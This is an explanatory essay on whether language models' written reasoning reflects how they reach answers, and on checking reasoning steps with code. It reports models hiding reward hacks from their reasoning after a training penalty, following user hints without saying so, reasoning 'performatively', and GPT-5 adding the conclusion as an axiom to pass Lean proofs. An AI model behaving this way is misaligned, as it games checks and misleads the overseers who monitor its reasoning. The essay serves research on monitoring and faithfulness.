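In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, rephrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, and then had Claude models give a final answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on the text. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

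For the bridge record, a developer could let the model write the two dates, insert "March to June is 5 months", and have the model continue. An answer of 5 would show that the model follows the written calculation. An answer of 3 is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the written calculation, or may have used it and corrected the mistake. Inserted text may also affect the model differently from text it wrote itself.

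In one family of models, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this holds for other models. As its title suggests, accuracy can look like unfaithfulness in these tests. A large model that can answer a question correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with it, so measured dependence falls as the model becomes more accurate, even if its explanations are no less faithful.

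The same difficulty affects early-answer tests. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 100 GSM8K problems, both with reasoning and with an instruction to give only the number. A response scored 1 if the two answers differed and 0 if they matched. The table gives the average score when the model reasoned once per problem and when it reasoned five times.

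| Model | Accuracy with one attempt | Score, one attempt | Score, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 0.270 | 0.891 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.260 | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 0.440 | 0.541 |

The test scores each attempt separately, so Claude's increase can't be a large gain in faithfulness from sampling more often, which is how Mehta interprets it. Drawing four more responses from the same model doesn't change what a typical response looks like, so the average should stay about the same. A difference of 62 points on 100 problems is also far too large to be chance.

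A fault in the software is more likely, because 78% accuracy is low for Claude Opus 4.5. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored over 90% on the same benchmark in Verma's tests. If the software failed to find the right number in some responses, the two answers would appear to differ, and the test would count each failure as faithful reasoning.

Even without such faults, if a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, this shows only that it can solve the problem without writing anything out. It may still have relied on its reasoning when it did write it out. Similarly, if the answer stays the same after a cited document is removed, the model may still have used that document when it was available.

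### Finding the steps that matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a response contributed to its final answer. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches that answer when it continues from the text s. The advantage of a step a is

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the problem setup, had an advantage of zero. The second, about the coordinates of point A, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

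The researchers estimated V by generating 50 continuations from each step of responses to competition and school maths problems, mostly with small Qwen3 models. With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so comparing neighboring steps would produce many false alarms. They instead looked for lasting changes across the whole sequence of steps, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed V by more than 10 points. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off, about 1.8% of steps were consequential.

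LLM judges then had to find these steps from the text alone. A perfect ranking of the steps would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02. Because the 50 continuations are a random sample, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of that.

Models trained for the purpose scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a correct answer. Part of this difference may be because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that gives the final answer, which makes it easier to identify.

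A step with zero advantage can still be useful. In the bridge record, the model will subtract the dates almost every time, so V is close to 1 both before and after the subtraction. The advantage is therefore near zero, although the answer may well depend on the calculation. The measure finds points where the outcome was still open, so it can miss steps the model used.

This also affects Du and colleagues' conclusion that thinking lets the model effectively solve more of the problems before it starts writing. They base this on the share of responses with a high chance of a correct answer at the first step, which thinking raised from 24% to 61%. But the continuations contain all the remaining reasoning, so a high chance at the first step shows only that the model usually reaches the correct answer, perhaps after a long calculation.

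The measure is more informative when the prompt includes a planted hint. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses had such a step. In most cases, the hint had determined the answer before the reasoning began, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it.

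### Comparing the text with internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still reasoning. They compared this method with forcing the model to answer early and with having a second model read the reasoning so far.

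On MMLU questions, many of which only require recalling a fact, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than the reader could. The models kept writing as if the question were still open, which the researchers call performative reasoning. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the researchers found more signs of genuine reasoning. Models backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so such moments are usually genuine.

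A probe alone shows that the activations contain information about the answer, not that the model has committed to it. Ending the reasoning early is a stronger test. When the researchers did this once a probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. On the easy questions, most of the reasoning text therefore made little difference to whether the answer was right.

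Jia and colleagues use another method to check whether the model bypasses its reasoning. They prevent the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so that the answer can draw only on the reasoning, and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token in the prompt and the reasoning.

The check on these measures used two models that acknowledged hints at different rates, 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected, but one of the attention measures gave the opposite order. With only two models, an uninformative measure would still give the expected order half the time, so this is weak support even for the measures that did. Blocking attention also doesn't fully separate the reasoning from the prompt, because the activations for the reasoning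 tokens can carry information from the prompt, including the user's remark, even if the words don't mention it.

### When the task requires written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, not as a complete account of how it reached its answer. A developer who wants to catch dangerous behavior needs only enough information to notice it, and METR's experiments suggest that the reasoning may contain enough.

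A model does a limited amount of work for each token, so a long calculation has to continue across many tokens. If the model can't hold the intermediate results internally, it has to write them down, where someone can read them. Emmons and colleagues make the same argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objected to Chen and colleagues' study on the grounds that following a hint takes almost no work. In the commenter's view, the study shows that models leave out influences simple enough to process without writing, but it doesn't test the greater danger, a plan so complex that the model would have to write it out.

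The other experiments partly support this view. Boppana and colleagues found more genuine reasoning on harder questions. In Du and colleagues' data, responses to the difficult AIME competition problems almost always had a consequential step, more often than responses to easier problems did.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because an explanation has to compress an enormous number of internal operations into a few sentences, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. On multi-step questions, many responses that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models. Larger token budgets also made models mention hints much more often.

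This defense is fair when a summary leaves out a minor influence. It is weaker when the omitted influence changed the answer, because someone reading the date arithmetic would then wrongly predict what the model will do next time.

The argument from necessity can also fail on a difficult task if the task contains an easy shortcut. A model may need pages of reasoning to repair a program but almost none to notice that the tests check three fixed values. Its reasoning can then be informative about the repair but leave out the shortcut. The bridge question is easy enough that a capable model could answer it without writing out any reasoning, so the argument gives no reason to trust the explanation.

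Future models may also need less written reasoning, because the more a model can compute internally, the fewer tasks will require it to write down its steps. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential thinking.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

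Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone monitoring only those terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

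These figures imply a large increase in hidden hacking. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If hacking increased by 26%, the same amount of work would produce 126 hacks at the end, with about 46 unmentioned, or four times as many. The number of hacks the model did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the features of the solutions track the number of hacks.

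This can happen without the model intending to conceal anything. Suppose it writes two responses that use the same hack, but mentions the hack in the reasoning for only one of them. A grader that can read the reasoning will penalize that response more often, so training will make the model less likely to mention hacks. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause.

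The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. A single comparison also can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Rules that score the wording of reasons

A validator can easily include a rule about the wording of the reasoning. For the bridge record, it might require the words "According to D1" or reject any explanation that mentions the user's guess. Such a rule checks only the words, and its usefulness depends on what happens after a rejection.

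Suppose a model follows a user's guess in 200 of 1,000 records and mentions the guess in 140 of those. Rejecting the 140 leaves 860 records, of which 60, or 7%, follow a guess, down from 20%. The rule helps here because the model had no reason to avoid mentioning the guess. But if the program sends each rejected record back with the message "Do not refer to the user's guess", the model can return the same answer and leave out the reference. If it always does so, all 1,000 records pass, and 200 of them still follow a guess without mentioning it.

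Training on the rule would have the same effect more permanently, as in Google's run. Rewarding required phrases has a similar weakness, since a model can write "According to D1" before an answer it took from the user. Using an LLM judge to score how convincing the reasoning sounds doesn't avoid the problem, because judges did poorly at identifying the steps that mattered in correct responses.

Applying the rule only to the visible reasoning field may not protect the separate thinking text. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalized a model for using the word "detector" in its final output and checked whether the word also became rarer in its thinking. As the title indicates, penalizing only the final output can also affect the reasoning.

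Developers can therefore get more from these rules by using them to flag records for a person to review, without feeding the results back to the model. To reduce hidden influences, they can reward what the model does instead of how it describes its behavior. For example, they could vary the user's guess across training prompts and reward only answers that match the documents, so that following the guess no longer increases the reward.

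Jia and colleagues change how the model is trained. One of their methods prevents the answer from attending directly to the prompt during each update, so the model learns to pass information through its reasoning. This method keeps the ordinary reward and needs no judge to score the text. In their experiments with models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, methods of this kind made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. Another option is to have the model write its reasoning as a program and to run the program for the answer. This guarantees that the answer follows from the written steps, but not that the model had good reasons for choosing them.

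## Checking reasoning steps with code

Code can check little in a sentence such as "March to June is 3 months". It can check more if the model writes its reasons as typed steps, which are separate entries that each have a stated kind, inputs and a result. Code can then check that the required steps are present, that each premise points to a supplied quote, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step matches the answer. If code also computes the answer from the steps, the answer is guaranteed to follow from them, but the steps can still misrepresent the question.

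### The bridge record in typed steps

In the bridge record, a list of three steps can replace the `reasoning` string:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    { "id": "s1", "type": "closing_date", "value": "1998-03-03", "citation": 0 },
    { "id": "s2", "type": "reopening_date", "value": "1998-06-03", "citation": 0 },
    { "id": "s3", "type": "difference", "inputs": ["s1", "s2"], "value": 3 }
  ],
  "answer_months": 3,
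  "citations": [
    {
      "source_id": "D1",
      "quote": "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998 and reopened on 3 June 1998."
    }
  ]
}
```

The number 0 refers to the first entry in `citations`. After the schema check, a program can test the steps like this:

```
check_steps(record, documents):
  reject unless the steps are one closing_date, one reopening_date
      and one difference, in that order
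  for each of the two dates:
      reject if its citation number has no entry in citations
      reject if the quote does not occur in the document it names
      reject if the quote does not contain the date
  reject if the inputs of the difference are not the two date steps
  reject if months_between(closing date, reopening date)
      is not the value of the difference
  reject if that value is not answer_months
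  accept
```

| Fault | What rejects it |
|---|---|
| No reopening date | the list of required steps |
| June misread as August, difference and answer 5 | the search for the date in the quote |
| Correct dates, difference and answer 5 | the recalculation |
| Correct steps, answer 5 | the comparison with the answer |
| A genuine date that belongs to another event | nothing |

Linking each date to a quote catches the misreading of June as August, which the earlier validator accepted, but it can also reject correct dates. If D1 read "closed on 3 March and reopened on 3 June 1998", a simple search for "3 March 1998" would fail. The required steps also depend on the question. For the Birch bridge, the model needs only one step, which copies the stated duration of five months.

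In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray could also compare intermediate results with the correct ones, because a program had generated the problems together with their solutions. Developers rarely have correct intermediate results for real questions.

### Steps chosen to fit an answer

Suppose D1 instead read "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998. It reopened to cars on 3 June 1998 and to trucks on 3 July 1998." The user adds, "I think it was four months." The model settles on four and then looks for dates that fit:

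| Step | Value | Quote |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 3 March 1998 | "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998." |
| Reopening date | 3 July 1998 | "It reopened to cars on 3 June 1998 and to trucks on 3 July 1998." |
| Difference | 4 | |

This record passes every check with an answer of 4. If the user had guessed three months, the model could have picked 3 June and also passed. A model that ignored the guess and counted a bridge as open only once trucks could use it would write the same steps as in this record. Only an experiment like those in the previous section can show whether the guess influenced the answer.

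### Letting code compute the answer

The model can also leave out the answer and write a program:

```python
closed = date(1998, 3, 3)
reopened = date(1998, 6, 3)
answer = months_between(closed, reopened)
```

A model can ignore its own prose, but an interpreter can't ignore the program. If someone changes June to July, the answer becomes 4.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this method, program-aided reasoning, with OpenAI's Codex model. Codex wrote Python, and an ordinary interpreter ran it. The table compares the share of problems solved this way with the share Codex solved using written step-by-step reasoning.

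| Task | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard, the same problems with larger numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Working out dates from descriptions | 64.8% | 76.2% |

The gain was largest where the arithmetic was hard. The researchers compared 25 pairs of written solutions, each pair solving the same problem once with small numbers and once with large ones. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model mostly chose the right calculation but got the result wrong. Python does the arithmetic correctly, so the programs that failed on 28% of GSM8K problems must mostly have misrepresented the problem or not run.

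Lyu and colleagues extended the approach in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the model translates a question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver suited to the task then computes the answer. The solver may be a Python interpreter, an interpreter for Datalog (a language of facts and rules) or a planning program. Young calls such reasoning faithful by construction.

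That description is right about the link between the steps and the answer, but the model still writes the steps. In the example with cars and trucks, it can easily predict that 3 July will give 4 and write the program accordingly, or even just write `answer = 4`. Banning such constants would be too strict, since `answer = 5` is a good program for the Birch bridge.

The translation can also go wrong without any outside influence. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems, which guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. In an example from the survey, the premises are that anyone who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. A person would conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but the solver returns "uncertain" because the translation never stated that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

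Comparing two models' independent translations of the problem catches some of these errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combines this comparison with expert review, but warns that both models may have misread a text in the same way.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Machine-checked proof is the strictest version of this arrangement. In the proof language Lean, the model writes the premises as axioms and the claim as a theorem. A small trusted program checks every inference from the axioms to the theorem, but it accepts any axioms the model supplies.

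Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, 87 to 99% of their files compiled. When the models were free to choose their answer, 85 to 87% of the compiled answers were correct on one set of problems and 70 to 72% on the other. The researchers found no systematic cheating in this setup. Models that couldn't prove a claim usually reported failure, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

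Splitting the work into two calls changed this. The first call translated the problem, and the second had to prove the theorem without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. An LLM judge classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Software can prevent this by inserting only the proof into the stored translation, or detect it by comparing the two files.

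DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms in the second call, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first. In one problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the claim is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the claim. The proof was therefore trivial but valid, and the answer, "true", was correct. Comparing files couldn't reveal the mistranslation because nothing had changed between the calls, and the LLM judge missed it too.

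The judge's verdicts also need caution because the judge found the translation faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers it examined from the single-call runs. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't establish a false conclusion, so in most of these cases either the reference answer or the problem was faulty, the reported answer didn't match the theorem, or the judge missed a mistranslation. Kim and colleagues found examples of faulty problems and of oversights by the judge.

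They also used a test that needs no judge, asking the model to prove a claim and, separately, its negation. If both proofs succeed and the premises don't contradict each other, the model must have translated the problem in two incompatible ways. On the larger set of 203 problems, this happened for 7 to 11 problems per model and prompt, and for at most 4 after the researchers removed faulty problems. The test can't detect a mistake that the model makes both times.

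### How well step checkers work

In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 solve GSM8K problems as lists of typed operations. The strict check requires consistent numbers, a path from the premises to the answer, and valid inputs and units for at least 80% of the operations. It accepted 514 of 1,200 attempts.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 471 | 43 |
| Rejected | 291 | 395 |

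Of the accepted attempts, 91.6% were correct, compared with 42.4% of the rejected ones. However, the check rejected 38% of all correct attempts, and only 56.3% of the problems had any accepted attempt.

The check rejects some correct answers because the model mislabels units. In one problem, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model labeled the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so the check rejected the correct total of $940. The unit rules also forbid dividing by dollars, so they would rule out calculating how many $3 bagels $15 can buy.

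It is also doubtful that the check mainly detected bad reasoning. An accuracy of 42.4% is very low for GPT-5 on such easy problems. Perrier mentions that responses were often cut off, so many rejected attempts may have just been incomplete. The main comparison, 69.8% with a looser check against 19.6% without typed steps, is even weaker evidence because the baseline asked only for answers.

Perrier bases the method on the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a statement is a type and a program of that type is a proof of the statement. The types here are only kinds of number, so a program whose result has the type "dollars" proves that the result is an amount of money, but not that it is Joseph's total spending. Perrier acknowledges that the typed steps may not be what determines the model's output.

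In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked steps while the model was still reasoning. A model translates each step into logic, and a solver tests whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. The step's score also depends on whether its assumptions are acceptable, which is partly decided by an LLM judge. When the score is too low, the model receives the error and rewrites the step. The table shows some of the results for seven models on eight benchmarks, before and after adding these checks.

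| Model and task | Correct answers | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, deductions about invented categories | 99.0% → 99.0% | 64.3% → 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, deductions from stated rules | 54.3% → 79.9% | 37.5% → 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tax law | 60.3% → 73.2% | 32.6% → 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, tax law | 77.9% → 77.2% | 55.0% → 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading comprehension | 61.9% → 54.6% | 46.3% → 16.1% |

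An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong. Gemini answered 99% of the first set correctly even though the software couldn't verify nearly two thirds of its steps, so probably either many of those steps were sound or the answers didn't depend on them. *VeriCoT* (2025), an earlier system, separates steps that contradict the premises, which are clearly errors, from steps that lack support and steps that the software can't translate, which may not be errors.

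The last row shows the opposite problem, because the steps became much easier to verify while the answers got worse. Some drop in unverified steps is also expected, since the method rewrites steps until they pass the same kind of check later used to measure them.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, combined code with LLM audits. One model extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the reasoning, so that it can't leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. Another model then turns the reasoning into typed steps. Code recalculates results, tests constraints written as formulas, and rejects references to later steps. An LLM judges deductions and assumptions, and the original model gets up to five rounds to repair errors. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking:

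| Task | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with VeryTrace | Calculation steps checked by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 competition maths | 83.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| Planning a robot's moves | 60.3% | 89.3% | 62% to 71% |
| Family relations in stories | 36.0% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

Code explains only part of these gains. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the code checks with LLM audits, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. It fell by about 4 points on average in planning and by 1.5 points on the family stories. On those stories, a method in which the model asks and answers its own checking questions reached 70.3% accuracy without code.

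In a separate test on GSM8K solutions, the combined checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

### Which steps code can express

| Kind of step | What code can check | What a person or LLM judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, dates and units | the calculation | whether these are the right quantities |
| Moves in a defined world, such as a grid | whether each move is legal and reaches the goal | whether the rules match the real situation |
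| Deductions from explicit rules | whether the conclusion follows | whether the translation keeps the meaning |
| Mathematical proofs | every inference | whether the theorem states the intended claim |
| Inferences from everyday language | little, unless someone writes down the background rules | most of the inference |
| Weighing evidence or values | whether required points and quotes are present | how much each point should count |

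How much code can check depends partly on the tools. Code could check many family relations with rules such as "a mother's brother is an uncle", but VeryTrace has only a few general patterns of deduction, so it left nearly all of that checking to the LLM. With the right tools, code can also check answers to questions about software. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) extracts formal steps from a model's prose explanation of a program and checks them with verification tools. Such tools are poor at picking out the relevant parts of a program on their own, so the model does that and the tools check its conclusions.

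Better tools help less with open-ended reasoning, which, as Young notes, can't feasibly be translated into symbols. Suppose a model were asked whether the town was right to close the Alder bridge for three months. A schema could require a step on safety and a step on cost, each with a quote, and code could add up the costs. If the model then concluded that safety outweighed the cost, a program could confirm that both steps were there, but it would have no rule for deciding whether the conclusion was right.
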